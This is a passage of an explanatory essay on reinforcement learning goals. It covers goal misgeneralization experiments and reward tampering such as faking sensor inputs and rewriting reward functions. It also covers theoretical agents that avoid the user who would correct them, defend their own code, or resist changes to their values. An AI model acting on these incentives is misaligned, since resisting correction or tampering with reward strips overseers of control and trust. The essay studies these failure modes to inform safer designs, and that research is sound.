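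A reward model can help because it predicts the reward for an imagined act, and the agent can learn from that prediction without performing the act. Dreamer trains its value function entirely on imagined experience like this. But the reward model also learned from past rewards, so its prediction for an act the agent has never tried is an extrapolation, which may be wrong in the same direction as the value function's.

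The delay can also protect a goal worth keeping. Byrnes gives the example of an addictive drug. If a person who has never taken it tried one dose, their brain's reward system would respond strongly, their value function would update, and they would want more. But they decide whether to try it using their current value function, which rates addiction as terrible, so they stay away despite the reward the drug would produce.

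Most people are glad that the two differ in this case. An agent could likewise avoid experiences that it foresees would change its learned objective. This could preserve a good objective, but it could also prevent a bad one from being corrected.

### CoinRun and the mazes

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) first demonstrated goal misgeneralization experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else is rewarded. The researchers trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places.

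The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran skilfully to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Varying the scenery, enemies and layouts during training had not prevented this, because the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels, agents went for it far more reliably.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the value function's estimates across 950 images from different parts of the levels. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The researchers then built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The value function gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so an agent following those estimates should have stopped there. But in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it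 kept moving right.

The policy and the value function had therefore learned different wrong goals from the same rewards. The policy moved right, while the value function gave high values to being next to the wall. Like Dreamer, these agents acted without using the value function, so editing it would not have changed their behaviour until they were trained further. A planner that used the same value function to rate the ends of its plans would probably have stopped at the wall.

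The maze experiments showed other ways for a goal to go wrong:

- A mouse learned to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. Placing the cheese at random within a small region around the corner during training was not enough to prevent this. The mouse relied on location until the region was quite large.
- Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The rewards had never determined whether colour or shape was the goal.
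- A third agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained where chests were twice as common as keys. When keys became twice as common as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its own inventory display.

Keys were useful in training and easier to get than opened chests, so the key collector came to treat them as something like an end, rather than just a means of opening chests. This mistake doesn't require two features that always occur together.

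"Move right" and "collect keys" are the researchers' descriptions of the behaviour, and other descriptions might fit. To define goal misgeneralization more precisely, Langosco and colleagues proposed comparing two explanations of an agent's movements, one that it is pursuing some goal and the other that it is following a fixed rule for responding to what it sees. Under their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when reward is low but the goal explanation fits better. In a small grid world with scripted movements, they calculated a probability of more than 99.9% that a walker heading for the goal's old position was goal-directed. For a walker that moved randomly until it crossed a memorized path, the probability was 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so the method is more useful as a definition than as a test.

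### How earlier goals affect later ones

Designers would like to know in advance which of the possible goals an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to reach objects with a given colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Some agents trained on one goal and others on two in succession, for 3 million steps each. Some mazes also contained a second object that gave no reward. They then had every agent choose between two objects, running 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairings of 24 objects. Some of these objects had colours or shapes the agent had never encountered.

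Nothing in the training required these choices to be consistent, but the agents mostly chose as if they had a stable ranking of objects. Brown and Young used three quarters of an agent's pairings to give each object a single score, and these scores predicted which object the agent preferred in 90% of the remaining pairings, excluding near ties.

Shape usually mattered more than colour. The cross shape had the strongest influence and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even when the two goals shared no features. If the goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and the new feature much less. For instance, an agent trained on a red cross and then a red diamond would learn less about diamonds because redness already accounted for much of the reward.

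This resembles what happened to the coin when the wall already had value. Brown and Young's explanation is similar. In their model, an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the goal's features, fastest for the most noticeable ones, until the sum reaches a target. They note that this resembles the 1972 Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning. Psychologists use that model to explain why an animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a bell later added to the light (blocking), and why an animal learns less about a faint sound when it is paired with a bright light (overshadowing).

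The model has 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents, each of which has a network with 4.8 million parameters. From an agent's training history alone, it predicted the favourite in 88% of pairings that weren't near ties, or 79% on a measure that excludes episodes where the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the most recent goal scored 77% and 72% on the same two measures. The order of the goals made little difference on average, since a version that ignored it did almost as well as the full model.

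The persistence of old goals is the most worrying of these findings for anyone who plans to change an agent's goal by retraining it with a new reward function. The new rewards correct only the ratings that affect performance on the new task. Old preferences that don't affect that performance can remain and reappear in other situations. It is uncertain how far this extends beyond simple mazes, because Brown and Young used one type of network and one training method, and trained each agent only once.

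Both studies trained only model-free agents, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method that adjusts the policy in small steps. They therefore provide only indirect evidence about agents that plan with a learned world model. The basic ambiguity should also affect planners, since a reward model trained only on coins beside walls has no data showing which of the two produces the reward. But planners may learn to favor a different feature. Brown and Young attribute the influence of shape to the type of image-processing network they used, and a planner's value function might instead work from the internal states of a world model that learned to predict video.

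The learned goal is easier to locate in a model-based agent than in a model-free one. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes points out that a model-free network may or may not develop foresight, depending on its design, and that any goal it pursues may or may not match the reward. In the model-based agents he considers, the source code sets up the world model and the value function as separate objects, so programmers know where each is stored even if they can't interpret it.

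### How a better world model can make matters worse

Ngo and colleagues argue that better predictions make an agent's incompetent mistakes rarer, but don't necessarily reduce goal misgeneralization. If a planner's reward model has a systematic bias, a more accurate world model can help the planner pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

Suppose an agent's reward model predicts 6 for reaching a distant wall and 4 for a nearby coin, when only the coin actually gives reward. At first the agent's world model is poor, and the best route it finds to the wall seems to have a 50% chance of success. The agent expects a reward of 3 from trying for the wall, so it takes the coin. Then the world model improves, and the agent finds a route that works 90% of the time. It now expects 5.4 from the wall, so it goes there instead. Its real reward falls from 4 to 0, even though its world model is more accurate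 and its objective hasn't changed.

Ngo and colleagues argue that this is possible but don't report an experiment on it. A better world model could also have the opposite effect by distinguishing things that a cruder one confuses, such as a parcel in a hedge and a parcel in a customer's hands. But that helps only if the reward model learns to treat them differently, which requires training examples in which they earn different rewards. The argument also means that a developer can't treat improving performance as evidence that the goal is right, because performance may improve for years while the agent isn't yet competent enough to act on its worst preferences.

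### Is reward what the agent wants?

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner concluded from this gap that reward is not the optimization target. He argued that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and habits led up to it. If a robot gets reward for putting trash in a can, training strengthens its ability to recognize trash and its tendency to pick it up. This doesn't automatically make the robot want reward for its own sake. If it later finds out that pressing a button delivers the reward, it has little reason to do so, because that wouldn't put away any trash.

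Turner's test is whether an agent reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. He predicted that reinforcement learning would not generally produce agents that make this choice. He also argued that designers shouldn't treat a reward function as a measure of how good each outcome is, since its purpose is to build the right habits.

*Reward Is Not Enough* uses the example of a songbird to show why the second point is reasonable. The bird needs to sing well, so better singing should earn more reward. But it also has to divide its time between practice and foraging, and practice is most useful when it sings badly. For that decision, worse singing should make practice more rewarding. Byrnes reports that bird brains solve this by sending opposite signals to the two parts that make these decisions, so neither signal alone represents what the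 bird needs.

Turner's original argument was about model-free methods such as PPO. He accepted that AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses unlimited computing power to search all possible plans for the one with the greatest reward, would pursue reward itself. He did not expect this of an agent that searches a few moves ahead and then relies on a learned evaluation, as AlphaZero does.

Critics objected that training selects for reward, so a policy that aims directly at reward should eventually beat one that aims at the task, at least in situations where the two aims lead to different actions. Byrnes replied that early rewards fit both aims equally well. An agent that happens to want to do the task first may then become capable enough to avoid the experiences that would teach it to want reward. The critics' conclusion therefore depends on whether training includes situations where the aims lead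 to different actions, and whether the agent explores them.

Another objection is that a model-free method can train an agent that tracks reward on its own. A contributor to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion of Turner's claim, gives the example of a choice between two levers, of which only the left gives reward. A simple network learns to pull the left lever. If the designer moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one until training slowly reverses the habit. But a network that has a memory of recent rewards and was trained on many such switches will change levers after perhaps five failures, even though its weights stay the same. The training method contained no planner, but it produced a network that responds to reward much as a planner would. Turner's conclusion therefore can't rest on the training method alone, though the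 example doesn't show that the second network would prefer reward to every task, since pulling the rewarded lever was its task.

The same discussion includes the argument that AlphaZero optimizes for reward because its search picks moves with high estimated chances of winning. For agents that plan, the answer depends on what rates the plans:

| What rates the imagined plans | What the planner pursues | When this can differ from reward |
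|---|---|---|
| The actual reward function | Reward | When the world model predicts the wrong outcome |
| A learned reward model | Whatever it predicts will pay | Also when a new situation separates features that used to occur together |
| A learned value function | Whatever used to lead to high returns | Also when the reward or the agent's habits have changed since it learned |

AlphaZero falls between the first row and the last. Its search uses the true result when it reaches the end of a game and learned estimates everywhere else. MuZero, TD-MPC2 and Dreamer use learned estimates throughout. Turner's conclusion holds for them in the sense that they pursue what their learned parts rate highly, which may be a wall. But those parts learned to predict reward or return, so the agents may come closer to pursuing reward than his trash-collecting robot does. If a reward model accurately predicts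 that an unfamiliar act will produce a large reward, the planner will favour that act even if it is unrelated to the task or is reward tampering, meaning interference with the process that computes the reward.

Human beings are the most capable planners available for comparison, and their behavior offers evidence both for and against the idea that capable planners pursue reward. Another contributor to the discussion, who has researched dopamine, notes that people plan their important decisions, yet they sacrifice themselves for others, and most say they would refuse to enter a machine that simulated a life of perfectly rewarding experiences. The contributor argues that people do pursue predicted reward but estimate it badly, because the thought of their family's grief outweighs everything else they imagine. On this view, a more intelligent agent would pursue reward more strictly.

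The drug example suggests that intelligence alone wouldn't bring an agent closer to pursuing reward. People who avoid an addictive drug often do so because they can predict its effects, including how much they would come to want it. Better prediction would bring them closer to pursuing reward only if they rated plans by how strongly their reward system would respond. Designers partly control whether an artificial planner rates plans this way, because they choose whether it uses a reward model or a value function to rate them, how far ahead it looks, and what information the reward model receives.

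An agent's learned goal can change if the agent keeps learning. Suppose the coin stops giving reward to the agent that values the coin and the wall at 5 each. The agent still goes to the coin at first, so at that point it is pursuing the coin and not the reward. But its combined value estimate halves with each unrewarded visit, from 10 to 5, 2.5 and 1.25, and it soon goes elsewhere. Over many visits its goal follows the reward, unless someone stops the updates or the agent finds a reason to stay away.

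## When an agent would tamper with its own reward

The delivery robot exploits a bad rule when it collects points by waving one parcel at its scanner all day, but the rule and the scanner still work as the programmer built them. The robot would be tampering with its reward if it taped a photograph of a barcode over the scanner, or broke into the computer that runs the reward function and made every scan worth a thousand points. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) analyse these two kinds of tampering separately in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, because changing the reward function's input and changing the function itself call for different remedies.

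An older name for tampering is wireheading. It comes from a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner ran wires into the pleasure centres of rats' brains, and the rats neglected eating to keep activating the wires. Software bugs can make similar tampering possible. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run any code by making a particular series of moves, and a capable agent might use it to set its own score.

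### Rocks and diamonds

In Everitt and colleagues' main example, an agent in a small grid pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. The designer wants only diamonds there. Each object in the goal area adds or subtracts a point at every step, depending on the setting for its kind. Both settings start out wrong, so rocks earn 1 and diamonds −1. If the agent crosses the tile where the user stands, the user corrects both settings. The agent can also flip either setting itself by stepping on that setting's tile.

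Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, and the goal area has room for all three.

| Agent | What it does | Final reward per step, by the settings then in force | By the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the reward it will receive | Sets both settings to 1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Plans with its current reward function and foresees changes to it | Avoids the user and collects the rocks | 2 | −2 |
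| Plans with its current reward function and ignores changes to it | Walks past the user, accepts the correction and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The agent that does what the designer wanted receives the least reward of the three, so anyone who chose among them by reward would pick the wrong one.

Standard reinforcement learning agents maximize the reward they will receive. At step k, such an agent chooses its actions to maximize:

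Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), with t running from k + 1 to m

Sₜ is the state of the grid at step t, Θₜ (theta) is the pair of settings in force at that step, and m is the last step. The agent's actions can change later settings as well as later states, so flipping a tile is as good a way to raise the total as pushing a diamond.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 2007, while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. The agent scores every future it imagines with the reward function it has at the moment of planning:

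Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Only one subscript differs, but flipping the diamond tile no longer helps the agent. An agent that now values diamonds at −1 will use that value in every future it simulates, whatever the tile shows by then.

Whether the agent avoids the user depends on how it predicts its own later actions. One version foresees that it will start collecting diamonds if the user corrects its settings. Under its current settings, a goal area with one diamond scores −1 per step and one with two rocks scores 2, so it takes a longer route to avoid the user. The other version plans as if it will always pursue its current settings. In its plans, it collects rocks and scores 2 per step whether or not it meets the user, so it has no reason to take a detour. It walks past the user, who corrects its settings.

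This second version tolerates correction but doesn't seek it. If the user stood in a far corner, away from the rocks, the agent might never go there. It can also act inconsistently, pushing rocks into the goal area and later pushing them out to make room for diamonds.

Some ordinary training methods may already differ in whether they take changes into account. Q-learning values each action as if the agent would choose optimally from then on, and earlier analyses that Everitt and colleagues cite suggest that it may naturally ignore changes. SARSA values actions by what the agent actually does next, and some variants may take changes into account. *How RL agents behave when their actions are modified*, a commentary on this research, also reports that some standard agents may ignore the possibility that someone will modify their actions, but it warns that the field makes strong assumptions about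 the agent or its environment.

### What the argument assumes

To work out these incentives, Everitt and colleagues draw diagrams in which arrows show what can influence what. An agent can have a reason to change something only if a chain of arrows leads from its actions, through that thing, to its reward. For agents that plan with their current reward function, they rely on three assumptions, each of which removes some arrows:

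- The reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through what the agent does. If other people or machines can read it, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- The reward function is uninformative about how the world works. If the user's corrections reveal something useful, an agent that foresees changes may provoke corrections to learn from them. The agent that ignores changes doesn't need this assumption, because it plans as if it will never see the later settings.
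- The reward function is state-based, meaning that it scores the state of the world and not its own settings. A rule that gave a bonus for having generous settings would bring back the reason to tamper, even for an agent that judged the future by its current rule.

Under these assumptions, an agent that foresees changes to its reward function can have only one reason to influence the function, which is to preserve it. An agent that ignores such changes has no reason to influence it.

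These are theoretical claims about incentives. The behavior of the agents in the grid is derived by assuming they act optimally, not observed in trained agents. A chain of arrows is necessary for an incentive but doesn't guarantee one. The analysis also leaves out side effects, so an agent with no incentive to change a setting might still ruin it while pursuing something else. Finally, the analysis assumes that the agent pursues the objective in the formula, which training doesn't guarantee. The CoinRun agents, for example, were rewarded for reaching the coin but ran to the wall instead.

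### Agents that treat the goal as unknown

An agent could also treat the user's feedback, including corrections, as evidence about the user's true preferences, which it can't observe directly. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning. In the grid, an agent that trusts the user goes to the user's tile as soon as possible, learns that diamonds are good, and collects them. It would give no weight to a source it considered unreliable. It can't gain by falsifying the evidence, because that wouldn't change the preferences it is trying to satisfy.

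The agent's weakness is that it never observes whether its guess about the user's preferences was right. The designer therefore has to tell it in advance how feedback relates to preferences, and if that account is wrong, the agent may dismiss a correction it should have accepted. An agent can also seek better evidence in harmful ways. Everitt and colleagues mention one that forcefully interrogates the user.

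In another design, the agent uses the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. In the grid, that policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user behaves can predict that this would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it collects diamonds, even if the actual settings still subtract a point for them. The designer no longer has to specify how feedback relates to preferences, but the agent needs a good causal model of the user. It may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy.

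Both designs can take a lot of computing. But unlike the agent that ignores changes, they can plan for a correction before it comes, so they may avoid actions they would later have to undo. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches in an agent that learns the user's preferences but is indifferent to changes in how it learns them. If the learning went wrong, the user could switch it off without resistance.

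### Fooling the reward function

None of this stops the robot from taping a photograph over its scanner. The reward function is unchanged, and the agent may not want to change it, but the information going into it is false. *Environmental goals*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes a designer who wants an apricot on a plate and rewards the agent when one appears. The agent learns to want a certain input to its sensors, and a capable agent will have ways to get that input other than putting an apricot on the plate.

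In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave four idealized agents a "delusion box", a device that rewrites an agent's observations before they arrive, using any program the agent chooses. The reinforcement learning agent has it report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Suppose the agent earns r̄ on average without the box, and believes with probability p that the box exists. Using the box brings in at least p. Leaving it alone brings in at most r̄ if the box exists and 1 if it doesn't, which averages to p·r̄ + (1 − p). The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once:

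p > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that earns 0.5 per step needs to be 67% sure of the box, and one that earns 0.9 needs to be 91% sure. Success at its real task delays the switch but doesn't prevent it, because a curious enough agent can become almost certain.

An agent that seeks a particular observation also uses the box. So does an agent that seeks to predict its observations correctly, because the box lets it make them trivially predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a reason to leave the box off most of the time, since the box can show it only what the agent itself put there. Ring and Orseau argue for most of these results rather than proving them.

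Their next result is more worrying than the prospect of an agent passively enjoying a faked reward. They allowed the environment to change the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement learning agent then acted exactly like one whose sole aim was to preserve its code, because it could keep its reward at 1 for as long as its code survived. It could also fake the reward without altering its other observations, so it would still see the world clearly enough to defend itself.

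### Rewarding what the agent believes

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, arrived at his remedy by thinking about his dogs. They were out of sight and quiet, and he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen. He used his mental model of them to judge that they were happy. Someone who cares about the dogs themselves has a reason to avoid any delusion that would stop him from knowing how they are.

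He proposed that an agent should first learn a world model and then score the situation that the model describes, instead of scoring its raw observations. In his main example, the world consists of three variables that are each true or false. The agent sees two of them and earns a point at each step if its action matches the third. The variables usually run through a repeating series of seven patterns, but at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them takes the wrong value. The agent can overwrite what it sees, but doing so earns it nothing because the points depend on the hidden variable. It would also soon lose its place in the series, since the chance of 100 steps without a disturbance is only about 37%. The agent therefore does not overwrite its observations.

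Hibbard notes that without the random disturbances, the agent would no longer need to look once it had learned the series. He gives worked examples but no general proof. The method also requires the designer to describe the goal before the agent has learned the model that the description must apply to. The goal "John Smith is healthy" works only if the finished model contains something that matches John Smith and something that matches health, so the designer again faces the problem of the unlabeled world model.

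A model-based agent is not necessarily safe. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a counterexample in which the state that the agent scores includes its own self-delusion, so some scoring rules favour being deluded. In his short defence, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard grants that the agent needs an accurate model, but observes that an agent without one has simpler problems, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a fair point about ignorance, but it doesn't answer the counterexample, where the fault is in the scoring rule.

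Everitt and colleagues developed Hibbard's idea in a second version of their grid. The agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it, and it gets reward for the diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can add a fake diamond to its view by stepping on a certain tile, like sticking a small picture to a camera lens. A standard agent covers its view with fake diamonds and then walks to the goal area.

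In principle, a reward function that takes the agent's whole history as input could prevent this by rewarding only the right moves, which in this grid are one step up, a few steps right, and a stop. But a designer who knew the right moves could simply program them. The more useful remedy is to give the reward function the agent's beliefs instead of its camera image. A fake diamond can be cleared off the lens later, revealing what is there, so learning to predict future images encourages a world model to keep track of the real diamonds. The agent's belief about them therefore stays the same when a fake changes the image.

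This depends on the reward function interpreting the agent's beliefs correctly. If it misinterprets some of them, the agent can seek out those beliefs, much as a planner seeks out errors in its value function. The meaning of a belief can also change as the agent learns. Everitt and colleagues imagine a world model that records 90% confidence in one possibility as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version that records the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still used the old format would reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresaw this might try to stop its world model from changing, which would protect its goal but prevent the model from improving.

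Using the same sensors for reward and navigation gives some natural protection against tampering. If the agent steers by the camera that determines its reward, faking the image deprives it of information it needs to steer. The delivery robot has no such protection if it steers by camera and earns its points through a separate scanner.

### Would an advanced agent do it?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent that learns its goal from rewards would probably tamper with its reward. When people send such an agent a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent has to work out what that was. One hypothesis is that the state of the world pleased them, and another is that sending the reward itself did.

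This ambiguity resembles that of the coin and the wall, but a designer can place a coin away from any wall, whereas nobody can give a reward without sending it. No observation can therefore refute the hypothesis that the sending was what mattered. The agent can test the intended interpretation, that the reward depends on what happens in the world, by interfering with the signal. If a high reward arrives when nothing good has happened in the world, that result refutes the intended interpretation but is consistent with the unintended one.

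The argument has six assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its surroundings, including where its reward comes from. It must understand the value of experiments, have little to lose from this experiment, and have no strong initial bias against the unintended hypothesis. It must have a wide enough range of actions for some way of tampering to exist. And it must be likely to beat weaker opponents who try to stop it. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* compares opposing such an agent to playing Go against the program AlphaGo.

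In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, the three researchers conclude from these assumptions that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with human survival. Ring and Orseau's survival result suggests why tampering might become harmful, since an agent that controls its own reward has a reason to act against anyone who could take that control away.

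*Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* limits this conclusion to agents that plan over the long term and are trained to be as competent as possible. It argues that systems trained to be as human-like as possible pose little risk. Cohen and colleagues discuss imitation, planning only for the near future, risk aversion, and inferring goals from human behaviour as possible ways to avoid the problem, but raise concerns about each.

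Critics who share Turner's view that reward is not the optimization target accept that an advanced agent would think of the unintended hypothesis, but they doubt that the agent would act on it. One describes a monk who understands that narcotics would feel better than any meditation and that taking them would change what he wants. He declines them because he currently wants other things.

Cohen replied that an agent's deeper motives don't matter. If Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House, one could predict his arrest without knowing why he wanted to. Likewise, if an agent adjusts its idea of success to fit the rewards it observes and then pursues success, it is pursuing reward, whatever its reasons. The reply is sound for that kind of agent, but the monk is a different kind. He uses experience to learn what narcotics do, but doesn't use it to revise his idea of success. So whether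 the reply holds depends largely on whether an agent takes reward as evidence about its goal, as Cohen's does, or merely has its goal changed by reward afterwards.

Even the monk's kind of agent might interfere with its reward. Quintin Pope, a researcher who sides with Turner, remarked that an AI would probably want to control the reward button, if only to stop anyone from using it to change the AI's values.

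### The paper moon

A planner with a learned value function resembles the monk. By default, it rates each imagined future with its current estimates, roughly as Schmidhuber proposed for reward functions. Byrnes illustrates the consequence with an example in which someone you admire enormously tells you that the moon is wonderful, and you come to love it. You then hear that a villain plans to blow it up. You could try to stop him, or you could arrange to believe that "the moon" is a white paper disc taped to your ceiling, which no villain is likely to attack.

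Byrnes argues that you wouldn't choose the false belief. You would have to plan the self-deception, and you would judge that plan by your present values, which don't count a paper disc as the moon. Suppose you rate the moon's survival at 10 and the disc's at 0, and you have a 30% chance of stopping the villain. Fighting him scores 3, while deceiving yourself scores 0, even though you would be perfectly content afterwards.

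A commenter objected that people often fail at this. Some bodybuilders inject synthol to look muscular without building muscle. People who value harmony among their friends avoid quarrels until the conflicts become harder to solve. In the commenter's view, you can't care about something if you can't tell it apart from an imitation. For example, if your idea of the moon is only a white circle overhead, a paper disc satisfies it.

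Judging a correction by your present values can then lead you to keep the mistake. Suppose you already count the disc as the moon and have a 95% chance of keeping it safe, which gives guarding it an expected score of 9.5. A friend tells you that the real moon is a rock very far away. If you accept the correction, you will have a 30% chance of protecting something worth 10, for an expected score of 3. By your present values, accepting it is the worse option, so you have a motive to reject it.

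Byrnes answered that the commenter was conflating several failures. A person may have the wrong target from the start, may let a short-term desire win over a long-term one, or may pursue a good goal ignorantly. None of these requires someone who loves the real moon to choose a false belief about it. He also pointed out that people can care about things they will never see. The commenter replied that the difficulty was in representing a thing, not in seeing it.

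The objection doesn't defeat Byrnes's argument, but it narrows the cases the argument covers. An agent's values will lead it to resist a substitute only if its world model already distinguishes the substitute from the real thing. The robot that can't tell a parcel in a hedge from a parcel in a customer's hands could count either as a delivery without deceiving itself.

The commenter also described people under stress who cling to the paper moon without having decided to. Byrnes's argument covers only deliberate plans, so it can't rule this out. Whether an artificial agent would drift in the same way depends partly on its training. Training might favor comforting beliefs if reward trains the world model directly, as in the case of Ned and the spider, but not if the world model learns only from whether its predictions come true.

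### Agents that protect their desires

By the same reasoning, an agent has a motive to avoid experiences that would change what it wants, like the person who refuses an addictive drug. Byrnes also imagines a man several years into a campaign to prevent nuclear war who is offered a drug or a meditation workshop that would leave him at peace with the world as it is. He turns it down because he wants the campaign to succeed and would abandon it if he were content. He is protecting his desires as a means to that end rather than for their own sake.

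This motive is strongest in agents that care about the distant future, and software would have more ways to act on it than people do. An agent with access to its own code might lower the learning rate of its value function, inspect each update and reverse the ones it disliked, or build a successor that couldn't be retrained. Hibbard showed that, under some common assumptions, an agent that can change its own utility function won't choose to.

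Byrnes considers this a strong tendency, not a certainty. An agent can have other desires, such as a desire to be virtuous, that make it welcome some changes. People often marry and have children knowing that it will change what they care about, and many are glad of it. People tend to resist only particular kinds of change, such as indoctrination.

The agent that avoided the user in the grid influenced its reward function only to preserve it, so its behavior depended on the reward function it started with. Its settings rewarded rocks, so it kept away from the one person who could correct it. If they had rewarded diamonds, it would have refused to step on the tiles and kept gathering diamonds. Anyone who hopes that a capable agent will protect its own good values therefore has to get those values in place before it becomes able to protect them. Byrnes warns that the desires an agent has by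 then may depend on the details of its training, perhaps even on the random numbers used to initialize it.

An agent that is indifferent to changes in its reward function has no reason to prevent harmful ones. The agent that walked past the user without a detour would also have walked past a vandal, and then pursued whatever goal the vandal had set. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice depends on whether it matters more for an agent to protect its reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

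## Objectives supplied by designers, users and human judges

If a capable agent will protect whatever goals it has, someone must give it good ones early. Proposals differ over who should do this. Yann LeCun would have designers write the objective in advance, while David Silver and Richard Sutton would let each user adjust it. In a method called ReQueST, people rate behaviour that the agent has only imagined. In another, called MONA, an overseer rates each step by how promising it looks, and training ignores later outcomes.

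### Costs and guardrails written in advance

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent that minimizes a cost, which is equivalent to maximizing a reward with the opposite sign.

The fixed part of the design is the intrinsic cost. Designers write it, and nothing the agent experiences can change it. It plays the role that pain and hunger play in an animal, and LeCun suggests that it could also include a drive to see nearby people happy. The agent learns a world model and a critic. The critic predicts the intrinsic cost still to come, so it is a value function with the sign reversed. The total cost of an imagined situation s is:

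C(s) = Σ uᵢ · ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ · TCⱼ(s)

Each IC is a fixed cost term and each TC is a term from the trained critic. The weights u and v can change to suit the task. The agent looks for actions whose predicted consequences have the lowest total cost. The designers therefore judge only once, in advance.

LeCun now calls this "objective-driven AI" and puts more weight on guardrails, which are cost terms that apply to every plan, whatever the task. In 2025 he named submission to humans and empathy as the two most important, alongside many simple ones such as not running people over. The appeal is that a planner can reject a harmful plan before acting on it.

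Suppose the delivery robot minimises its travel time in minutes plus 1,000 times the chance of hitting someone. The pavement takes 10 minutes and carries no risk, so it scores 10. A short cut through a playground takes 6 minutes with a 1% chance of hitting a child, so it scores 16, and the robot stays on the pavement. But if its world model wrongly puts that chance at 0.1%, the playground scores 7 and the robot cuts through. The guardrail is the same in both cases, but its protection depends on a learned prediction, and a planner tends to pick plans for which such predictions are too favourable.

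A fixed cost also has the problem that Everitt and colleagues raised for reward functions that take an agent's beliefs as input. If the world model's representation of a child changes, the guardrail may stop responding to children, even though nobody can edit the guardrail itself.

The closest experimental test is *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023), which adds a learned predictor of safety costs to a Dreamer agent. In one version, the agent imagines many sequences of actions before it moves. If enough of them stay within a cost limit, it chooses among those by reward. Otherwise it looks for the sequences with the lowest cost. In simulated tasks where robots must reach targets without touching hazards, the agents had almost no violations. Planning under a learned cost can therefore work, at least when the cost is easy to measure. The simulator recorded every contact with a hazard,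 but no simulator has a comparable signal for empathy.

Byrnes's central objection in his 2023 reply to LeCun was that LeCun lists things the intrinsic cost might contain but never writes it as code. He argued that an agent built from the list would probably try to escape human control, and that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that gives strong reason to expect a capable agent to be controllable or to care about people. LeCun generally answers such worries by saying that engineers will make AI safe the way they made jet engines reliable, by refining the design over many years. That approach requires people to be able to keep correcting the agent, as does Silver and Sutton's proposal.

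### Signals that the user combines

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose that agents learn from the measured results of their actions. They argue that if an expert rates each idea before anyone tries it, the agent can't discover ideas that the expert would underrate. For example, they would reward a cake recipe based on whether the user reports that the cake was tasty, rather than whether a cook approves of the recipe.

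Silver and Sutton sketch a design in which a neural network learns to combine measurable signals, such as exam results, profits or carbon dioxide levels, into a reward that suits the user's request. The agent learns to maximize this reward. The user judges the results, for instance by reporting how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network. The set of signals and the channel for user feedback stay fixed. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimization at two levels, in which a little human feedback guides a lot of independent learning, but they report no experiment.

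In their main example, a user asks the agent to "improve my fitness", and the reward depends on the user's heart rate, sleep and steps. They give no formula, so suppose the network starts by adding up thousands of steps, hours of sleep and the fall in resting heart rate, each with a weight of 1. The last two plans in the table adapt objections that Byrnes raised.

| Plan | Steps (thousands) | Sleep (hours) | Fall in heart rate | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 | Score with weights 0.5, 3, 1 | Score with weights 0, 3, 1 |
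|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard training and an early alarm | 16 | 5 | 6 | 27 | 29 | 21 |
| An evening walk and a regular bedtime | 8 | 8 | 4 | 20 | 32 | 28 |
| The step tracker strapped to a paint shaker | 100 | 8 | 0 | 108 | 74 | 24 |
| The user drugged to sleep | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 48 | 48 |

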